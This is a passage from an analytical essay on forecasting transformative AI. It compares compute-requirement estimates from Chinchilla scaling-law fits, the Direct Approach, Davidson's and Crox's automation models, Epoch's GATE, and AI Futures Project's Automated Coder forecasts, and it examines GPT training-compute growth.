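1. An ideal judge would need 5,600 ÷ 50 = 112 tokens.
2. The excess loss must therefore fall to 1.76 ÷ 112 ≈ 0.0157, about a fourteenth of Chinchilla's.
3. Many combinations of model size and data would give this loss. The cheapest is the one at which αA/N^α equals βB/D^β.
4. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × N × D.

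The original fit has A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that these values did not fit DeepMind's own data well. They recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, repeated the fit, and obtained A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
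|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Parameters | 1.0e14 | 5.5e13 |
| Training tokens | 2.7e16 | 7.2e14 |
| Tokens per parameter | about 260 | about 13 |
| Training FLOP | 1.7e31 | 2.4e29 |

The correction reduces the requirement about 70-fold, although both fits describe the same training runs. The corrected fit has a higher E, so it attributes more of the observed loss to the text itself and less to the model. At Chinchilla's size, the excess loss is 0.23 on the original fit and 0.16 on the corrected one. The excess loss also falls faster with compute on the corrected fit, where halving it takes about 49 times as much compute, compared with about 88 times on the original.

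The original values were wrong because DeepMind's researchers averaged the fitting errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made their optimisation program stop too early. They also rounded the values they printed. With the rounded exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the worked example gives 3e31 instead of 1.7e31.

Convergence Analysis, an AI scenario research group, found a similar change when it ran Epoch's code with both fits. The median requirement fell from about 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP, and the median year moved from 2054 to 2044. These requirements are higher than in the worked example because the code uses whole distributions for the slowdown and the length of text.

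A change in the slowdown matters even more than the correction:

| Slowdown | FLOP, original fit | FLOP, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5e35 | 2.0e33 |
| 50 | 1.7e31 | 2.4e29 |
| 250 | 5.2e26 | 2.8e25 |

The lowest figure is about three times the largest training run that Epoch knew of in 2023. The highest is ten orders of magnitude above it. Making the text ten times longer has the same effect as reducing the slowdown tenfold. Either change raises the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude on the original fit and 5.6 on the corrected one.

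The corrected fit is also open to doubt. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs with the usual procedure, then looked for other parameter values that matched each set at least as well. When the fits were extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the predicted compute needed to reach the same loss differed between fits to the same set by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread came from imperfect optimisation, but in an artificial example where both fits were within 1% of the best possible, the predicted compute still differed 75-fold.

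Their test extrapolated by a factor of 300. The worked example extrapolates to 400,000 times Chinchilla's training compute with the corrected fit, and to nearly 30 million times with the original fit. The 70-fold difference between the two fits is therefore a low estimate of the uncertainty, even if the formula is right.

Chinchilla's formula may not be right. An older law from Kaplan and colleagues has no irreducible term, so forecasters using it would have no E to subtract. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the two. On one L-shaped selection of training runs, its error when extrapolating furthest was 1.57, against 9.82 for Chinchilla's formula. With the full set of runs, the errors were almost equal, at 2.32 and 2.46. The new formula's advantage seems to depend heavily on which runs are available for fitting it, and a better fit to existing models doesn't show which formula holds at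 a millionfold larger scale.

### From the requirement to a date

Barnett and Besiroglu used a 70% confidence range for each input, about 10 to 289 for the slowdown and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the necessary length. Because the answer is sensitive to both, the resulting distribution was extremely wide. Part of it fell below the compute of past training runs, so they reduced the probability of those values and of values slightly above them.

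Barnett drew a narrower conclusion from the method. Assuming 2022 algorithms, he thought 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP the most likely range and 1e40 a reasonable hard upper bound. Later in 2023, he centred his estimate near 1e32 FLOP for that year's algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. He deliberately set this estimate below the method's distribution, which he regarded as an upper bound.

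Epoch AI made a similar adjustment in an interactive forecast. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 1e25, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, so a requirement of 1e32, seven orders above 1e25, became 1e30. The fraction reflects a judgement that the bound is probably at most a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as developers keep using models of this general kind.

Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that, with Epoch's 2023 default inputs, the forecast gave a median year of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance of it by 2050. Epoch warned readers not to take the output as its authors' overall view. The median later changed with the model and its inputs. Convergence Analysis reported a median of 2033 in May 2024, and Epoch's page now gives 2029.

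Convergence Analysis also changed the inputs that gave the 2033 median. Requiring ten times as much convincing text moved the median to 2057. Assuming that judges were only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076. Epoch assumed much worse judges, but nobody has done the experiment that would rule out judges this good.

The date also depends on how fast spending grows and algorithms improve. Hadshar replaced Epoch's assumptions about these with forecasts from a 2022 tournament on existential risks, and left the compute requirement unchanged. The median moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' forecasts, and to 2065 with those of the "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Slower growth in spending made the largest difference. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2070 was still 53%, while the superforecasters'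 own estimate was 3.75%. They evidently doubted more than Epoch's growth rates, although they were also using a stricter definition, based on economic growth rather than an AI's ability to write like a scientist.

### Whether imitation gives an upper bound

A developer might build transformative AI with much less compute than the Direct Approach suggests, because a system can be competent without imitating people. For example, a program can play Go brilliantly and still be easy to distinguish from a person. For this reason, Sempere described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and thought the report should have said so more prominently.

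The bound holds only if imitation is enough to do the task. That is plausible for chess, where the moves are the whole performance. A scientific paper, however, reports work done elsewhere, so a model could write a convincing paper about measurements that nobody had made. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge unlimited time and tools, so the judge could repeat the experiment. But a scaling law for internet text cannot show how much compute a model would need to pass that check.

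Barnett accepted much of this objection. He said he was trying to predict when language models could reason reliably over long sequences, and he agreed that science requires more than thinking well. The method is therefore better for bounding the compute needed for reasoning in text than the compute needed for transformative AI, which is defined by its effects in the world.

The derivation treats language as stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics stay the same and that a long enough sample represents the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that this isn't strictly true, and Sempere wondered whether it could hold for texts that announce new discoveries. If it doesn't, a model might closely match the scientific papers in its training data without being able to write the next important one.

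Barnett and Besiroglu suggested testing the bound without waiting for transformative AI, by calculating it for noughts and crosses, chess and Go and comparing it with the compute that developers actually needed. If the bound were far too high for all three, forecasters would have some idea of how much to reduce it for research, though games would still be a poor guide to tasks with no clear winner.

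### Rare errors

Loss is an average over tokens, so it can hide mistakes that matter. Suppose a model imitates people perfectly except that it writes something no person would once in every 5,600 tokens. This adds only about 0.00018 to its loss, roughly 1% of the excess loss allowed in the worked example. If the wrong token is the sign in an equation, the whole paper may be wrong. A programmer or an insurer would care much more about this error than about a slightly unusual adjective, but the loss does not account for this difference in importance.

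The constant slowdown has a related problem. A model with an excess loss of 0.0157 could write one absurd token in every 64 and be perfect otherwise. Any reader would notice within a paragraph, long before 5,600 tokens. A slowdown of 50 is reasonable only if the model's differences from people are small, numerous and hard to see. Sempere gave badly drawn hands in AI pictures and unnatural chess moves as examples of more noticeable errors, but he was criticizing only the formula for when the judge stops, and he didn't expect it to cause much error.

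These cases could invalidate the upper bound, since a model could reach the target loss and still be unfit for research. Obvious blunders would show up in the proposed experiment with human judges, because they would reduce the measured slowdown. A subtle mistake in a long proof would be less likely to show up unless the judges had the time and skill to check every step.

### The supply of text

Under the original fit, the worked example needs 2.7e16 training tokens, about 20,000 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. If all eight billion people on Earth each wrote 1,000 words a day, they would take seven years to produce that much text. Under the corrected fit, it needs 7.2e14 tokens, which they would write in about ten weeks.

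A larger model can make up for only some missing text, because the term B/D^β doesn't depend on the number of parameters. To bring that term alone below 0.0157, developers need at least 3e15 tokens under the original fit and 1e14 under the corrected one. With less text, a model of any size would fail the test.

More recent work makes the lower figures more credible. *Chinchilla Scaling* had already shown that the original fit recommended about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, although DeepMind's other two methods supported the 20 it used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method and results in various ways and found that the practical advice still held. This favours the corrected fit, in which the number of tokens per parameter stays roughly constant as models grow.

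The scaling law doesn't show that enough text exists. It describes ordinary internet text, while the argument concerns scientific papers, which are far scarcer. It also doesn't cover text that models write for one another. *Skaling* gives reason for caution about the exact shortage too, because on the full set of runs, Chinchilla's formula had an error of 1.98 when extrapolating to more data, compared with 0.88 for the newer formula. If human text runs out before the target, the Direct Approach gives no finite compute requirement, and developers would need another way to train.

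### Reinforcement learning

Developers already use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. This now makes up a large part of the training of leading models. A program that passes its tests earns the reward whether or not a person would have written it that way. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more capable and useful while making it easier to distinguish from people, which would lower its k-performance.

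Results from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this. METR's time horizons for models such as o3, which OpenAI trained partly by reinforcement learning, depend on whether the work succeeds, regardless of whether it looks human. Redwood Research's findings on very large programming tasks also concern work whose results are easy to verify. Neither shows how much compute reinforcement learning saves compared with imitation.

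Reinforcement learning weakens the case for using the upper bound, or five sevenths of it, as a central estimate. It doesn't refute the bound, which allows for methods that need less compute. Epoch judged the bound too high by only a few orders of magnitude for deep-learning models that produce their output one token at a time. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually still work this way, so the judgement covers them, but Epoch didn't measure how much compute such training saves. Barnett and Besiroglu mention that researchers have found power laws in reinforcement learning too, but those laws describe success at particular tasks, and nobody can convert them into a length of convincing text.

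How much compute the new route saves depends on the task. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the result, as it can for most code and some mathematics. An expert may need months to judge whether a research question was worth asking, which raises Cotra's problem of long horizons again. For such work, models may still have to learn mainly from what people have written, and the estimate based on imitation remains more relevant.

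## Estimates from the share of work AI can already automate

Another approach is to start from the share of paid work that AI could already take over and estimate how much more compute it would need to do the rest. Estimates based on brains or on human writing instead set a target that doesn't depend on how much present AI can do. Davidson's 2023 model supplied the method but still based its target on the brain. John Crox's 2025 update started from present systems.

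### From the first tasks to the last

Davidson assumed that training an AI to do every cognitive task people earn money for would take about 1e36 FLOP, in line with Cotra's biological anchors. Davidson's interactive model measures effective compute relative to 2022, so the figure is the compute needed with 2022 algorithms. He weighted each task by how much people earned from it in 2020.

He then estimated how far below this target AI would start to be useful. The effective compute gap is the factor between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. His central estimate of the gap was four orders of magnitude, with about two more between 1% and 20%. If automating all tasks takes 1e36 FLOP, AI could therefore do 20% of them at 1e32 FLOP and about 1% at 1e30.

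Nobody had observed AI crossing such a gap, so Davidson combined seven indirect considerations. These included how quickly performance improves with scale in different domains and how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. If a modest increase in brain size makes an animal much more capable, the gap may be small.

Differences in training compute suggest that the gap could be large. AlphaStar and GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, both had just under 120 million parameters. But AlphaStar, which learned largely by reinforcement learning, took about 2e23 FLOP to train, compared with 1e19 for GPT-1, a 20,000-fold difference. If some jobs need AlphaStar's kind of training and others only GPT-1's, their compute requirements could differ by four orders of magnitude even for networks of the same size. These comparisons don't measure how the share of the economy's work an AI can do changes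 with scale, however, so the size of the gap is largely a matter of judgement.

### Feedback from AI research

Davidson's model simulates the years up to full automation:

1. The effective compute of the largest training run grows.
2. When a run passes the threshold for more tasks, AI takes them over, provided there is enough computing power to run it. The people who did them move at once to the remaining tasks.
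3. When AI can do 6% of the economy's tasks, which in the model means 20% of the tasks in AI research, investors "wake up" and spending accelerates.
4. AI also does a growing part of the research on chips and algorithms, which brings the next threshold closer.

The model includes diminishing returns in some areas of research, but its central assumption for software is generous. Doubling the inputs to software research makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient (1.25 doublings). With Davidson's central values, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in about 2036 and all of them by about 2040.

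Feedback affects what happens after full automation more than when full automation happens. In Crox's version, AI progress barely speeds up until AI can do more than 80% of AI research. The effective compute of the largest models then grows by about ten orders of magnitude in two years. Crox thought AI's help with research brought full automation forward by only one or two years.

The size of the effect is hard to estimate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* compares the group's new model with its previous one, which implicitly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The model's builders changed their views more because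 of these revisions than because of new evidence.

### Counting up from the systems of 2024

Davidson's original figures imply that AI can do almost no paid cognitive work below 1e30 FLOP. Crox put the leading systems of late 2024 at about 1e27 FLOP, a thousand times lower, yet AI researchers were already using them for parts of their work. He concluded that Davidson's compute requirements were too high at every level of automation, and he re-estimated them starting from the lowest level.

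Crox first estimated the training compute of each system. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, took about 3e25 FLOP to train. Assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, he calculated that this was equivalent to about 5e26 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. For OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he guessed the number of parameters from the prices customers paid, which gave about 1e27 FLOP for o1 and 5e26 for Claude.

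He then estimated that such systems could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's figures put six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100%, of which two lie between 1% and 20%. Suppose that each doubling of the share between 1% and 20% takes the same multiple of compute, which works out at about 2.9. A system at 2.5% has then already covered 0.6 of the six orders and has 5.4 left:

1e27 × 10^5.4 ≈ 2e32 FLOP

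This matches Crox's figure and is nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's. The table applies the same rule to other starting shares. It also shrinks or stretches the whole curve to match the narrower and wider gaps that Crox considered.

| Share of AI research tasks in late 2024 | 4.5 orders from 1% to 100% | 6 orders | 8 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3e31 | 1e33 | 1e35 |
| 2.5% | 1e31 | 2e32 | 2e34 |
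| 10% | 2e30 | 3e31 | 9e32 |

With Davidson's gap, raising the starting share from 1% to 10% divides the compute requirement by about 34. With a starting share of 2.5%, widening the gap from 4.5 to 8 orders of magnitude multiplies the requirement by more than a thousand. The guess about the starting share, which is the one Crox changed, therefore matters less than the guess about the gap.

He admitted that the share was hard to estimate from data. METR had found that the models of mid-2024 could do tasks that took a skilled person about half an hour. In a later METR test of AI research engineering, the best models matched experts who were given about four hours. These results show that AI could do some useful work, but not whether that work was 1% or 10% of a researcher's job.

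Crox also checked the share against what researchers might pay for AI. He reasoned that if AI could do 1% of the work of somebody earning $500,000 a year, researchers might pay roughly $500 a month for it, and he suspected they would pay more. This makes a share far below 1% unlikely, but it cannot distinguish 2.5% from 10%, because a tool can be worth paying for without replacing any whole task.

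### A lower requirement or faster growth

Crox also raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's measurements. Running the model with each change separately gives these dates for full automation:

| Requirement | Growth of about 2.5-fold a year | Growth of about 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1e36 FLOP | 2040 | late 2034 |
| 2e32 FLOP | 2032 | late 2028 |

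The lower requirement alone brings the date forward by eight years, and faster growth alone by between five and six. Together they bring it forward by only 11 or 12 years, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. For somebody who accepts Epoch's growth figures but not the 2.5%, the date in this table is 2034, not 2028.

Crox's overall forecast was about 2030. He expected growth to slow, because continuing at the same rate would soon require each company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. His aggressive scenario reached full automation in 2026, his central one in 2027 or 2028, and his conservative one, which combined a requirement of 1e35 with much slower growth, around 2035.

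### GATE's borrowed requirement

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses a similar curve in a model of the world economy, where output pays for more chips and research, which then automate more work. Its default requirement is 1e36.5 FLOP (about 3e36), with a range from 1e33 to 1e41.

Epoch took both the central figure and the range from Cotra, and Davidson's 1e36 also comes from Cotra. The three models therefore provide only one independent estimate of the requirement, even though their economics differ. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2034 as GATE's date for AGI with median settings, which is earlier than either Cotra's or Davidson's original date. The earlier date is not evidence that AI needs less compute.

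The borrowed figure also has the wrong base year. Cotra's estimates are based on 2020 algorithms, while GATE counts effective compute from the start of 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, five years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 240, so 1e36.5 on Cotra's base would be close to 1e34 on GATE's. Epoch doesn't mention adjusting for this when it explains the figure.

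GATE uses a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute:

share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (orders of magnitude above the start ÷ gap)

Here, the start is the point at which AI begins to add to the 10% of tasks that are already automatable, and the gap is the distance from the start to the full requirement. By default, the gap is 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, from the largest training run at the beginning of 2025 (5e25 FLOP) to the full requirement (1e36.5 FLOP). That is 5.9 orders of magnitude, which puts the start at about 4e30 FLOP. From there, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of all tasks.

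With these settings, larger training runs automate no additional work until they are about 70,000 times the size of the largest run in early 2025. Crox objected to nearly the same feature in Davidson's curve.

GATE partly avoids the problem by letting a model compute for longer on each task. It assumes that two extra orders of magnitude of compute when running a model can replace one order of magnitude of training compute, up to five extra orders of running compute. At that limit, a model can do tasks that would otherwise need a training run about 300 times larger, though each task costs much more. The training requirement therefore depends partly on how much the user is willing to spend on each task.

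### What a share of tasks measures

The three models start from very different shares. Davidson thought that the AI of 2023 could readily do less than 1% of the economy's cognitive work, since it was earning less than $100 billion a year. Crox put the share at 2.5% for late-2024 systems, but counted only AI research tasks. GATE's 10% covers the whole economy and is based on the world's past spending on computers and on research about automation between 1987 and 2017. Most of that automation happened long before modern language models. Putting GATE's 10% into the table based on Crox's method would therefore wrongly suggest that AI needs only 3e31 FLOP.

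Crox's calculation has a milder form of the same problem, because he measured progress in AI research but applied a gap that Davidson had estimated for cognitive work in general. In Davidson's model, AI can do 20% of AI research when it can do 6% of the economy's tasks. If the same ratio held at lower levels, 2.5% of AI research would correspond to 0.75% of the economy. The rule that gave 2e32 would then give about 1.5e33 for all economic tasks, roughly six times as much. At 12-fold annual growth, this would add only about nine months to the wait.

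The share of tasks AI can do is also a poor measure of how much it changes work, because people may do far more of a task once AI makes it easy. For example, researchers who had time to test three variations on an idea might test hundreds if AI wrote the code. AI that could do 5% of their old tasks might speed up their work by more than 5%.

Tasks that AI cannot do have the opposite effect. GATE treats tasks as complements, so extra work on one is worth less if the others don't keep up. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for some tasks, and the workers it displaces do not move to others. With GATE's default setting, the total output of labour then grows as follows:

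| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | Output of labour compared with before |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.9 times |
| Half | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 35 times |
| 99% | about 1,200 times |

These figures would be higher if displaced workers could move, but the last few tasks would still matter most. Forecasters therefore need a good estimate of the top of the curve to predict when AI will transform the economy, but they can observe only the bottom.

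### Whether the last tasks follow the same curve

Davidson's program calculates the threshold for every share of tasks from just two numbers, the requirement for full automation and the gap. One critic who examined the code found that this has an odd consequence. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need 1e39 FLOP instead of 1e36, but the requirement for 20% stays at 1e32. The gap must grow from four orders of magnitude to seven, and the program then moves the other thresholds too:

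| Share of tasks | Requirement of 1e36 | Requirement of 1e39 |
|---|---|---|
| First tasks | 1e30 | 3e28 |
| 5% | 4e30 | 3e29 |
| 10% | 1e31 | 3e30 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 50% | 5e33 | 1e35 |
| All | 1e36 | 1e39 |

Raising the difficulty of the hardest tasks has also made the easiest ones easier, so AI reaches 6% of tasks about two and a half years sooner and investors respond sooner. There is no obvious reason to expect this in the real world, since finding that running a company takes a great deal of reinforcement learning would not make data entry easier to automate.

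The critic rewrote the program so that the thresholds below 20% depended only on the threshold for 20%. In a second test, AI could do 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP and a clever trick was enough to automate the rest. Full automation moved a little over a year earlier in the original program and 3.4 years earlier in the new one. The shape of the curve can therefore move the date by a couple of years even when forecasters agree on the compute needed for 20% and for full automation.

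The same assumption underlies Davidson's claim that, for a fixed requirement, a slower transition from 20% to 100% brings full automation earlier. A wider gap lowers the early thresholds, so AI attracts investment and helps with research sooner. Crox's calculation instead fixes the bottom of the curve, so a wider gap raises the requirement and delays full automation. Neither result is an error, but forecasters who refer to a "large gap" need to specify which end they hold fixed.

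Davidson's claim also assumes that whatever makes the transition slow does not delay AI in other ways. For example, good data for the harder tasks might be scarce. AI companies would then automate the easy tasks but disappoint their investors, who would cut spending. The transition would be slow and full automation would come late, even if the compute requirement were modest.

Davidson defends the percentage as a convenient scale for AI's progress from its present abilities to human ones, which sceptics can treat as an arbitrary measure of capability. That defence is reasonable for a simulation whose endpoint is set separately. It does not help Crox, because he has to place present systems on the scale, and if the scale is arbitrary, a score of 2.5% does not show how far they are from 100%.

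Forecasters can at least test the lower part of the curve. If the share of research tasks AI can automate doubles with every 2.9-fold increase in effective compute, it should rise from 2.5% to 10% with about 8.4 times as much compute, which would take about ten months at 12-fold annual growth. Crox's central scenario was slightly slower, with 10% by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026. Reaching 20% on schedule would support his starting point but would be weak evidence about the remaining 80%, where he relies on Davidson's four orders of magnitude.

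### The compute needed for an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, bases its requirement on quantities that are easier to track than the share of all work AI can automate. Its target is the Automated Coder, which only has to do the work of an AI company's programmers, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. This should require less than automating all cognitive work, so the requirement isn't comparable with either 1e36 or 2e32.

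The main difficulty with the December 2025 version, which extrapolates METR's time horizons, is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo wonders whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. These horizons are about ten doublings apart, so if a doubling takes four months, the choice shifts the forecast date by about three and a half years.

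The shape of the trend matters even more. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. The group therefore expects each doubling to be easier than the last. Assuming steady doubling instead, with Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, delayed the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Using a much faster recent trend, in which the horizon doubles about every four months, brought the date back to 2030 even with steady doubling.

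Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they follow the uplift minus 1 and assume in a simplified version that it grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

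Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, ending in spring 2028. If the present uplift were 1.2, near the top of one METR estimate that METR itself thought too low, the wait would be 33 months. If it were 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the wait would be 13 months.

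The full model turns these numbers into a compute requirement. It uses a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The present uplift and its growth rate determine part of the curve, and the forecaster chooses how long the tail of difficult tasks is. The model then finds the level of compute at which AI can do the whole job. The forecaster doesn't have to choose a time horizon, but the result still depends on an assumption about the last tasks to be automated.

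The other new method uses revenue. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score, and the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster guesses how much the leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder, and the model converts that revenue into a score and effective compute. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of training models.

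All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before settling his own. The methods also use the same forecast of effective compute growth. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had reached it using separate assumptions.

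The group has quickly moved its forecasts earlier. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder around the start of 2030 and Lifland expected it in mid-2032. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The August medians were slightly earlier again. With Brendan Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for mistakes and omissions. Since August, all the group's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

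The forecasters also check their dates against *AI 2027*, which they published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. If progress continued at the higher rate, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This check doesn't require an estimate of the compute needed, but it assumes that the scenario's later steps are as well judged as its early ones.

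*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier again. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the group's model, it comes after the Automated Coder. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

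The change followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and his colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each case, it would be speeding up progress by about 1.2 to 2.5 times. The low end would give much less reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

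## Whether each scale-up multiplies training compute tenfold

When transformative AI arrives depends on how quickly training runs grow, as well as on how much compute it needs. Forecasters often measure that growth in generations of OpenAI's GPT models, and assume that each half generation, such as GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, multiplies raw training compute by about ten. Estimates for models released up to early 2025 fit this assumption fairly well. GPT-5 did not fit it, and since then a model's name has been a poor guide to the size of its training run.

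### Where the tenfold unit comes from

In the 2023 debate that Habryka moderated, Cotra said the compute requirement should be framed as a number of jumps from "GPT-N to GPT-N.5". Kokotajlo doubted that an AI that could work as a remote OpenAI engineer would need as much as four orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4. Cotra thought four was about right, and pointed out that this was "less than two GPTs", so the system would arrive before GPT-6.

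She assumed that a full generation multiplies compute by a little more than a hundred. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also puts OpenAI's historical increase at around a hundredfold for each whole-number GPT version. If two equal half-steps make up that increase, each must be tenfold.

The unit is convenient because people remember roughly how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-3.5. But compute wasn't the only cause of that improvement. Cotra suspected that each half-generation had also taken hard work on the network's design, on splitting the training across many chips, and on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful product. A forecaster who expects the next tenfold increase in compute to bring a similar improvement is assuming that this other work will continue.

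### Training compute by model

Epoch AI's table of notable models gives these estimates, from which the multiples follow:

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Multiple of predecessor | Months since predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8e19 | | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9e21 | 106 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 163 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 2.6e24 | 8 | 30 |
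| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1e26 | 10 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no estimate | probably below 1 | 6 |
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 2.9e24 | | |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0e25 | 10 | 9 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 12 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 1.4 | 5 |

Training compute grew 8- to 10-fold at each of the three half-steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, and by about as much at each of xAI's first two steps with its Grok models. The full generation from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a 68-fold increase, somewhat less than the hundredfold that two tenfold half-steps would give. The time between half-steps varied much more, from 4 to 30 months, so forecasters can't work out how long generations will take by counting them.

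Companies also choose a model's name after seeing how well it performs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. If so, OpenAI called it GPT-4.5 because its performance was disappointing for a GPT-5, and part of the regularity in the table comes from how companies name models.

The estimates are also rough. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in one model could make a true fivefold step look tenfold. A mid-2025 edition of the estimates put GPT-4.5 at only 6.4e25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's total, and Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP, almost as much as the later estimate for Grok 4.

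The newer figure for GPT-4.5 fits OpenAI's description better. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who said that the company had been "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to combine several clusters of chips because no single one was large enough. But he was describing a goal, and the newer estimate may simply reflect what OpenAI said about the model, since it is exactly ten times the estimate for GPT-4.

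Epoch AI's table has no estimates for models after September 2025. A September 2026 summary of Epoch AI's findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, as in recent years, it would have risen about sevenfold by then. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing the details, or growth may have slowed. The summary may also be out of date, since the data centre it lists as the largest no longer is.

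Developers had the equipment for a larger run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, NVIDIA chips that each perform about 1e15 FLOP per second. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, Colossus 2 could complete 4.7e27 FLOP in three months, about nine times Grok 4's training compute.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

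According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, if it had followed the old pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's whole training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although the exact numbers are uncertain.

Until 2024, developers of most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found much better ways to post-train "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it required far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

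Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, OpenAI could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while keeping post-training spending at $2 million. The factor of ten is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies across benchmarks.

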